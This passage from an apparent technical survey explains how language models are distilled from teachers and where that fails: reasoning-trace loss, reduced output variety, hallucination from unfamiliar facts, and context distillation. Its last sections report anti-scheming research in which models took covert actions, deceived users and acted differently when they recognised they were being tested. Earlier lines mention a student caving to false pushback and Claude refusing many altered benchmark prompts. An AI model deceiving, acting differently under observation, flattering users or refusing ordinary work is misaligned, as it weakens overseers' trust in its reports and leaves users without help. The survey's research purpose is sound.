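Lu also used the method to restore an ability that fine-tuning had weakened. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 per cent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on chat prompts unrelated to the company. The instruction-following score recovered to 83, and the company score rose to 41.

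### Access to the teacher, and what remains to curate

The teacher has to score text that another model wrote. Lu's version needs one probability per token, and fuller versions need the teacher's probabilities for many or all of the alternative tokens. A closed teacher usually can't supply these probabilities, but Song and Zheng describe several substitutes. The teacher can continue replies that the student has begun, which gives ordinary fine-tuning data closer to what the student itself would write. A second model can learn to tell the teacher's replies from the student's and reward the student when it mistakes the student's reply for the teacher's. Or the developer can use the differences between the teacher's and student's replies to write a marking scheme for each question.

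On-policy distillation also leaves a curator little to work on, because there is no file of teacher outputs to read, sort or reject. The teacher's preferences reach the student as numbers, including any preferences the developer would have filtered from text. The developer can still choose the teacher and the questions.

The choice of training questions strongly affects how much the student learns. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher and student disagree, but the teacher's preferred tokens are still among the student's likely ones. The questions didn't need an answer key. Training on them raised a 1.7B student's score on six maths benchmarks from 25.7 to 46.2, close to its teacher's 48.4. The student reached 43.0 with a bank of real questions and 41.1 with questions it wrote without that training.

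*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4.

### How on-policy distillation fails

A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Li and colleagues tried two teachers for a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between them. The second was DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve.

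They then made the improved 1.5B model the student. With the 7B model as teacher, it fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, just as it did when the teacher was its own earlier version. DeepSeek had made the 7B and original 1.5B models from the same data by the same recipe. As teachers, the two gave the student nearly the same training signal, so it had little new to learn from the 7B model, even though that model scored higher.

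Long replies also cause problems. When Li and colleagues cut the student's replies after 1,000 tokens and let the teacher finish them, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.02. Training worked best with replies capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in training, and in the 15,000-token runs the instability began at the ends of replies and spread backwards. The imitation-learning bound's assumption about recovery fails here because the teacher can't always correct a reply that has already gone wrong.

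Zhang and colleagues studied runs in which the student's replies grew long and repetitive while its agreement with the teacher stayed high. Part of the cause is how little an update can do for a rare token. For a small step, the change in the sampled token's probability p is proportional to

|A| · p · (1 − p)²,

give or take a factor of two. At p = 0.5 the last two terms come to 0.125, and at p = 0.001 to 0.001. If the teacher prefers a token that the student almost never writes, the student will seldom sample it and will learn little when it does. The negative scores on its usual tokens only tell it what to stop doing.

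In one batch, the student's end-of-text token, which ends a reply, had a score of −22.5 and accounted for 32 per cent of the influence that 200 selected positions had on one another. The student learns not to stop in its usual way but doesn't learn the teacher's way, so it keeps writing. Repetition is easy to predict, as in the traces Just and colleagues examined, which probably explains why the teacher and student continue to agree.

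Ordinary fine-tuning helps here because the forward KL makes the student give some probability to everything in the teacher's text. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 of the teacher's replies and got better results, an advantage that lasted to the end of training. Zhang and colleagues instead switched to the forward KL only at tokens where the student gave too little probability to the teacher's choices. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in maths and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming.

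Showing a teacher the answer does harm here too. Some developers use a model as its own teacher by giving one copy the solution and having it score the replies of a copy that can't see the solution. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested this on five reasoning models and found that accuracy on maths contests fell by up to 17 per cent of its starting value.

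### When a teacher beats ordinary fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues found that a teacher's benefit fades with more data, and this held for Llama students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Below 80,000 examples, GKD consistently beat fine-tuning on the dataset's own replies. At 150,000, the 8B student did better with fine-tuning alone.

With all 939,000 examples, the 8B student averaged 51.6 after fine-tuning and 51.5 after GKD. The text-only method, which trained it on five of the teacher's outputs per question, gave 50.5, mostly because the student did worse on instruction following. The teacher, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 66.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the shared training data, but the 15-point gap suggests that the student's size was the limit, and that neither soft labels nor more text could overcome it.

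Distillation has its clearest advantage on small specialised datasets. With about 1,000 examples for each task, GKD beat fine-tuning at translating from Assamese, summarising dialogues and answering school science questions. It also worked better in general training when the student had first gone through ordinary fine-tuning, which agrees with the warm-up results above.

### Losing the reasoning trace

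The loss trains the student to match the target text, including what the text leaves out. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with short explanations but no separate reasoning trace. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete trace before answering.

On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have called the training a success. The damage spread to other subjects, including the school maths problems in GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace 60 per cent of the time and got 80 per cent of the answers right. It was right 98 per cent of the time when it wrote a complete trace, which implies about 53 per cent when it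 didn't.

A dataset without reasoning traces can include an empty reasoning block or omit the block, and the choice made a surprising difference. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, omitting the block eliminated all reasoning traces on chemistry, while including an empty one preserved 71 per cent of them. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the block. In both cases, the model's default format did more harm than the alternative.

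The simplest repair is to include an empty reasoning block but exclude its tokens from the loss, so that the student isn't trained to skip its reasoning. This preserved many more traces in three of the four models. Having GPT-5-mini write the missing traces worked even better for Qwen and Llama. For Olmo-3-7B it was the worst option, leaving complete traces on only 22 per cent of GSM8K problems, mainly because the model began traces and didn't finish them. These figures measure only whether the traces are present, not whether they are correct.

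### Loss of variety

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text usually makes a model's outputs less varied, because the teacher's text is so uniform. Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy fall throughout fine-tuning for this reason. A student trained with the forward KL still has more varied outputs than its teacher's data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity in the open Olmo 3 family. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and compared how much the meanings differed. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety. A second model, which started from the fine-tuned one and was trained on broader data from several sources, ended up only 38 per cent below the base model. The broader data is a likely but unproven cause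 of the smaller loss, because the datasets differ in more than their number of teachers.

Variety fell most on questions about contested values, by 78 per cent on one set. Varied wording can hide this loss. On story prompts, the distilled model used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more alike. Turning off the model's reasoning didn't restore the variety.

Some of the lost variety is welcome, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83 per cent of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38 per cent on a programming test. A single reliable way to explain discounts might be acceptable for the maths tutor, but a developer who wants to draw many samples and pick the best would lose more.

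On-policy distillation has a reputation for narrowing outputs further. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that 18.5 per cent of a teacher's tokens had high entropy, meaning several alternatives were plausible, compared with 6.8 per cent of its student's. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6B student with all four combinations of forward or reverse KL and teacher-written or student-written text. Reverse KL caused the drop in entropy, while training on student-written text raised entropy slightly. The effect of the divergence was two to three times larger. They ran each combination once per teacher, but the pattern held for all three teachers. A developer who wants variety can therefore keep the student-written text and replace the reverse KL.

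Self-teaching can make a model's answers less varied even when two kinds of answer are equally good. In a toy experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the demonstrations were the student's own correct samples. The kind of answer the student slightly favoured at the start supplied more of the demonstrations, which made that kind more common still, until the other disappeared.

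### Repeated rounds

The same feedback can build up when each student becomes the next one's teacher. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first, and after enough rounds the output loses most of its variety and sense. After nine rounds, one of their models responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

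Sampling alone can start the loss of rare kinds of explanation. If a teacher uses a number line in 1 per cent of its explanations and the developer keeps 100 of them, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 has a number line. A student that exactly matched a set without number lines would never draw one, and neither would any model trained on its outputs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the collapse depends on discarding the old data each round. It didn't occur when synthetic text accumulated alongside the original human text. For the maths tutor, that would mean keeping a stock of teacher-written explanations in the training data every round.

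Verifying outputs in each round can reduce errors. A judge that passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct output by 4.75 each time, so errors shrink from round to round if the student otherwise copies its data faithfully. But verification can't restore a correct method that has already disappeared, and it compounds the judge's biases in the same way. If a judge accepts one style 10 per cent more often than another, the favoured style will grow from half the outputs to 72 per cent after ten rounds.

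## Which abilities and knowledge the student gains

A student can match its teacher's text closely and still lack most of the teacher's knowledge. How much students gain was publicly debated in 2023, when developers were training small models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that they performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. The developers of Vicuna, one of the best-known students, claimed it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

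### The imitation debate of 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims. They gathered ChatGPT outputs already online: about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with Discord chatbots. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' replies at least as good as ChatGPT's.

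However, training on more ChatGPT data did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval or Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Scores were sometimes lower than before this training. Using a larger base model did raise scores. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
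| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time. Two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt agreed 83 per cent of the time. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

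Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability, and that fine-tuning on a modest amount of text mainly teaches it to use what it already has. Their own results limit that conclusion, because narrow training on factual questions closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. But that benchmark counts only exact matches, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. Some of the drop in score after training on conversations, and some of the gain after training on short answers, may therefore be due to the format of the answers.

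Other work from 2023 suggested that richer outputs would transfer more. In Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM gave a reason with each answer. Asked how much more carpet a room of 11 by 15 feet needs if its owner already has 16 square feet, PaLM would first state that area is length times width. The student learned to produce the answer and the reason as separate tasks, with the loss

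L = L_label + λ · L_rationale,

where λ sets the weight of the reasons. A tag at the start of the input tells the student which of the two to write, so in use it can give the answer alone.

A 220M-parameter student trained with reasons needed only an eighth of one dataset to beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. On the other three datasets, it needed between 25 and 80 per cent. A 770M-parameter student beat PaLM itself on one benchmark, using 80 per cent of the available training data. However, that student was trained on human labels for a single task, while PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt.

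Orca (Mukherjee et al., 2023), from Microsoft, applied the idea more broadly. Its 13B student learned from about 5 million ChatGPT outputs and 1 million GPT-4 outputs, with both models prompted to explain their reasoning. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score and matched ChatGPT, but trailed GPT-4. Orca had far more training data than Vicuna, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

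### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1 and six student models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. The students received only supervised fine-tuning, for two or three passes over 804,745 examples.

These examples, often called R1's outputs, came from more than one source. About 627,000 covered maths, programming, science and logic, and their traces came from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek selected these traces by rejection sampling, checking answers either with rules or by having its older model V3 compare them with a reference answer. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The other 178,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused part of V3's training data for them.

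| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
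| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

For the second-last row, DeepSeek trained the 32B student's base model directly with reinforcement learning. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of over 5 million attempts. The distilled student still scored 25.6 points higher on AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating the supervised data at about $10,000, excluding the reinforcement learning that made the teacher good. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), found it most surprising that about 800,000 good examples were enough to turn other models into reasoning models.

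Whether distillation or reinforcement learning produces the better small model seems to depend on the teacher, the questions and the reinforcement-learning method. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone might never catch up with a distilled one, but more recent results don't support that as a general rule. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation for models from 0.5B to 7B. At 32B, a model trained with DAPO, a newer reinforcement-learning recipe, also beat a distilled model with the same base. A simpler recipe did worse at that size, possibly because its questions were too easy. Developers can also use both methods, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models further.

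The R1 students solved contest problems with numerical answers, which takes more than style, so it became hard to maintain that imitation transfers only style. OpenThinker3, trained on open data, later scored higher than DeepSeek's 7B student. But these experiments differed from Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 experiment in several ways at once. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest set used in 2023. They included full reasoning, most had verified answers, and the base models were stronger.

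Much of the 2023 argument still held. Qwen students trained on the same examples scored between 28.9 and 72.6 on AIME, so the base model still mattered a great deal. Training focused on one area also still mainly improved that area. Maths made up 49 per cent of the examples, and the 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but trailed it by 16 points on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

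### Format and style

The student usually learns format most easily, and if it is a base model, this can account for much of the improvement in its score. One way to estimate how much is to put a few correctly formatted examples in the student's prompt before training and measure how much they alone raise the score.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a student's gain comes from learning the answer format. The task is to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Qwen3-8B started at 1.2 per cent accuracy. With examples in the prompt, 89 per cent of its finished replies had the right format, but accuracy stayed between 1 and 2 per cent, and more than half of the valid answers copied a starting molecule. After training on traces from the open-weight model Kimi K3, it scored 31.0 per cent,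 so format explains almost none of the gain.

Even the length of a trace can be a matter of style. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the six R1 students with R1 on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal questions. The students' overall distribution of trace lengths was close to R1's, but they often wrote most on different problems, and the correlation between their pattern and R1's was only 0.32.

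### Checking, backtracking and effort

Students learn procedures from traces. *ReJump* (2025) compared distilled models with their teachers and base models on MATH-500 and the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. The students checked their work more than the base models did, and in most cases their reasoning was structured more like the teacher's. A smaller share of the solutions they tried were correct, but they got more final answers right because they tried more solutions and varied them more. They also picked up the teachers' tendencies to keep working after finding the answer and to lose track of earlier results.

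By contrast, the chemistry student became less likely to use phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Qwen3-8B used them in every trace before training and in 13 per cent of traces afterwards, close to the 11 per cent of Kimi K3's training traces that contained one. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have written this way because the prompt asked for concise traces in a fixed format and because it could see the correct product while writing. A teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to check its work, and a student trained on its traces can lose the habit of checking.

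Trying to restore the habit with an instruction to consider alternatives made such phrases about 2.4 times as frequent but didn't improve accuracy. An instruction to think longer produced longer traces but didn't increase the number of right answers.

The student also gave in to pushback. After training on the teacher's traces, its accuracy was 3.7 points lower when the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, than when they neutrally asked it to review the answer. Two rounds of training on the student's own outputs then steadily raised its ordinary score to 42.8 but widened this gap to 9.2 points, which the ordinary score doesn't show.

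Hu and colleagues tested whether the R1 students reason longer on problems that need it, by measuring how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracked the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned models built on similar bases. The students were still more accurate on average than the instruction-tuned models, at 90.0 per cent compared with 85.7, but they used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer.

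Hu and colleagues' conclusion that distillation damaged an ability the models had before is too strong. DeepSeek started five of its six students from models without instruction tuning, so the comparison isn't a true before-and-after test. Human response times are also a rough guide to how much reasoning a language model needs. The gap between R1 and its students is better evidence that the students learned to reason at length like R1 without fully learning when R1 does so.

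A student can only learn procedures that appear in the text. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, the student completed 24.4 per cent of web tasks when its teacher had a larger thinking budget, compared with 41.5 per cent when the teacher had a smaller one. The larger budget didn't lengthen the teacher's visible traces. The proposed explanation is that the teacher did more of its reasoning outside those traces and wrote down something closer to a summary.

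### Facts and confident guessing

Facts transfer less readily than procedures, and trying to teach them can do harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. For each question, they drew 10 answers at temperature zero, using different example prompts, and 160 more with random sampling. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

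The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at answering other questions. A simple equation described the accuracy on new questions well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N),

where N is the size of the training set and the other counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Suppose half the set is unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the equation gives 40.6 per cent. Once it has learned everything, it gives 36.4, slightly below the starting constant.

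Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing those facts also worked. Training on facts the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong gave the best result, 3.1 points higher than training on facts it already knew perfectly.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how this kind of training teaches guessing. If the student has no basis for linking a question to its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best single distribution for all of them is

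P_guess = argmin_P Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. The solution gives each answer the probability with which it occurs among them. Suppose the training data includes 100 unfamiliar questions about people's birthplaces, and the answer to 20 of them is London. The student does best by giving London a probability of 20 per cent every time, and some other town the rest of the time. It never learns to decline, because the teacher always named a town.

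Kang and colleagues tested this by changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions. On multiple-choice questions, they made half of those answers B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, Llama 2 7B's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model declined to answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, it declined about equally often whether it knew the answer or not.

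Fact-checking the outputs can't solve this problem, since every answer in Gekhman and colleagues' data was true. The problem depends on whether the student already has some knowledge of a fact, and a developer can find that out only by testing the student before training. The teacher's "I don't know" answers can't replace this test, because they show gaps in the teacher's knowledge, and a smaller student will usually have many more.

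*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduces the effect and attributes it to forgetting, because the weight changes that store new facts disturb old ones. The two explanations can both be right, with guessing accounting for confident answers to unfamiliar questions and forgetting for new mistakes on questions the model used to get right. Freezing some of the weights reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2. So did self-distillation, which uses an earlier version of the model as the teacher and still lets the model learn new facts. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca's data, which a teacher model generated. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another sign of interference. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

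Distilled reasoning models have lost factual accuracy in tests. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared four R1 students and Qwen3-14B, another distilled model, with their base models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two factual tests. Each distilled model's average score across the two tests was lower than its base model's, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points. The Llama 8B student lost the most, falling from 63.2 to 47.2 per cent on TriviaQA. R1 itself was more accurate than V3 on both tests, but its students did not inherit that improvement. The students' confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether their answers were correct.

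*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found, using three other tests, that four R1 students gave more untruthful answers or false judgments than the instruction-tuned versions of their base models.

These results don't establish that unfamiliar facts in the training data caused the decline. Yao and colleagues saw similar losses in models trained with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's outputs, and traced some errors to students repeating the same faulty reasoning. They also found that the size of the weight changes didn't simply explain the losses. To test the effect of unfamiliar facts directly, researchers could sort R1's examples by whether each base model could already state the facts in them, then train students with and without the unfamiliar examples.

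### Unfamiliar tasks

Hu and colleagues compared models on tasks ranging from close to the training data to quite far from it. On syllogisms, the R1 students averaged 96.4 per cent, compared with 83.9 for the instruction-tuned models. On everyday causal judgments, the gap was only 67.1 to 64.8, and the 32B student did worse than its counterpart. Only the Llama 70B student was trained from the model it was compared with. It improved on both tasks, from 96.9 to 100 on syllogisms and from 81.9 to 85.4 on causal judgments. Some of what students learn seems to carry over to tasks further from the training data, with smaller gains on tasks that depend less on formal steps.

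Changing how a familiar problem is presented can also lower a model's accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Leading closed models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average, and up to 100 per cent on some changes. When one prompt contained several independent problems, open-weight models from 7B to 120B also did worse on the later ones.

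This means that a good AIME score is weak evidence of general mathematical ability. The earlier OpenThoughts student was similarly brittle, solving one version of a word problem but failing another. The comparison doesn't show that distillation causes this brittleness, because it doesn't separate distilled models from others.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student that beats its teacher has usually been trained for the task, while the teacher has only been given a prompt. This was true of the 770M model that beat PaLM and the 7B student that classified Supreme Court opinions better than R1. The student's training data also tends to contain information that the teacher lacks at test time, such as human labels, a critic's decisions or the majority answer from several samples.

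The chemistry experiment shows that both the data and the base model matter. The teacher, Kimi K3, scored 57.4 per cent without seeing the products. The 8B student reached 42.8 per cent after all its training, but a student based on the newer Qwen3.8-27B beat the teacher after training on the same traces, so the traces weren't what limited the 8B student. The two base models differ in both size and pretraining, and either could explain the difference between the students.

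Even the 8B student beat its teacher, Kimi K3, by wide margins on three types of reaction, including oxidations and reductions. The dataset often leaves out the chemical that drives these reactions, so Kimi K3 tended to predict no reaction. When given the recorded product, it could explain the change, and the student learned from those explanations. Aneesh and colleagues count the teacher's "no reaction" answers as real errors, but part of the student's advantage probably comes from familiarity with this dataset's omissions. The student has learned to predict a reaction even when the list of ingredients seems incomplete, so it might give a worse answer to a chemist who lists every ingredient.

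### How tests can flatter a student

Judges reward the qualities a student copies most easily. Gudibande and colleagues found much the same trends with GPT-4 as with crowd workers, so replacing people with a model didn't solve the problem. They recommend using subject experts and harder prompts. A judge from the teacher's model family may also favor the student, a bias that the preference-leakage experiments measured.

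A student may also score well on a familiar benchmark because it saw the problems in training. DeepSeek took its maths training problems from contests before 2023 and removed text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test. It acknowledged that paraphrases could get through this filter and that benchmarks released before 2024 might be contaminated. Alibaba and Meta had built the student models, so DeepSeek also had no control over their pretraining data. New problems are the best protection, and results from several contests are more reliable than results from one, because each AIME paper has only 15 questions.

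Comparing a distilled student with GPT-4o can also be misleading, because GPT-4o doesn't write long reasoning traces. On one set of contest problems, it averaged 711 tokens per answer, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning alone. A student's win over GPT-4o therefore partly reflects its longer reasoning. A developer who wants to know what the training added should compare the student with its untrained version, which needs the same token limit and a few examples of the required format.

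For the maths tutor, the 500 held-back questions resemble the training set, so they mainly measure how well it handles familiar problems. The developer could add newly written problems, reword some of the old ones, and include a few on topics outside the training data. A tester could also tell the tutor that a correct answer of £40 is wrong, since pupils will do the same.

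## Training without the prompt that produced the outputs

The maths tutor's developer told the teacher to explain every step to a fourteen-year-old, then left that instruction out of the training pairs. If c is the instruction and x the question, the teacher wrote each output y with probability p_T(y | c, x), but the student sees only x and y. Its average loss on a question is

L = −Σ_y p_T(y | c, x) log p_S(y | x),

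which is lowest when p_S(y | x) equals p_T(y | c, x). At that point the student answers a bare question as the teacher answers the same question with the instruction attached. Researchers call this context distillation. It turns something a model does when told into something it does by default, and c can be any text that fits in a prompt, including a set of examples, a policy or a whole document.

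### Where the method came from

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had written a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Models behaved better when this prompt preceded every request, but the prompt required extra computation and took up part of the limited text a model can process at once.

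Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have had a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64. The team therefore trained the model to reproduce the effect of having read the prompt, with the loss

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt and X is text from a large corpus. This version uses soft labels, and the teacher and student start out as the same model. The distilled models were about as free of toxic language as the prompted ones. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted models about 53 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost a little.

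*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) trains a student model on text written by a teacher model. The teacher gets each input with full instructions, and the student gets the same input with few instructions or none. In a test on ten language tasks, the teacher's prompt included a task description and four examples, while the student saw only the raw input. The teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Training raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7, about three quarters of the way to the teacher's, and the student processed 11.1 times fewer tokens.

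The student can attach the new behaviour to the wrong cue. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues taught a student to perform one of four tasks when given that task's number, then reshuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task came only with its own kind of input, the student did the task correctly 68 per cent of the time with the right number and 61 per cent with a wrong one, so it was mostly relying on the input. When every task came with every kind of input, it scored 70 per cent with the right number and 16 per cent with a wrong one. A maths tutor trained only on word problems could learn to be patient only with word problems.

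### Putting a document into the weights

The context can also be a document, such as a hospital handbook. The teacher answers questions with the handbook in its prompt, and the student learns to answer them without it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls training on many questions more robust than training on a single one. That makes sense, because an answer about visiting hours contains nothing about infection control.

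*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses on-policy distillation instead. The student writes replies without the context, and the teacher scores them with it. When the context is a document, its facts are usually new to the student, so a developer has to watch for the confident guessing that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI has used context distillation to teach safety rules to its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes the procedure:

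1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests, with the text of the relevant policy in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and have it reason and reply.
3. Have a judge that can also read the policy score the outputs, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and replies.
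5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to set the reward.

The reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns the content of the rules as well as the behavior they require. In one example, a user used a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message, went through the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refused. Earlier methods used written rules to label the training data, but didn't teach the model the text of the rules.

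o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a range of safety tests. It was harder to trick into harmful replies and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers and the other three models don't.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) later compared two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, before and after the training. OpenAI trained them on a policy that forbade covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. It then tested them with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, in more than 180 environments that different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to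 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Those figures probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, the training only cut deception from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, though OpenAI measured this differently. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements that it was being tested from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) therefore describes the behaviour as significantly reduced but not eliminated. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some unsafe behaviour to the base model, so it may predate the policy training.

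### Why the prompt's influence survives the filter

Deliberative alignment works only if the policy's influence survives the filtering. The influence of an unwanted instruction survives in the same way. If the filter's acceptance rate, a(x, y), depends only on the question and the output, the odds between any two acceptable outputs in the kept data are

q_c(y₁ | x) / q_c(y₂ | x) = [p_T(y₁ | c, x) / p_T(y₂ | c, x)] · [a(x, y₁) / a(x, y₂)].

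Now let q₀ be the data that the same teacher and filter would produce without the instruction. The terms for the filter are identical in both cases, so they cancel when one set of odds is divided by the other:

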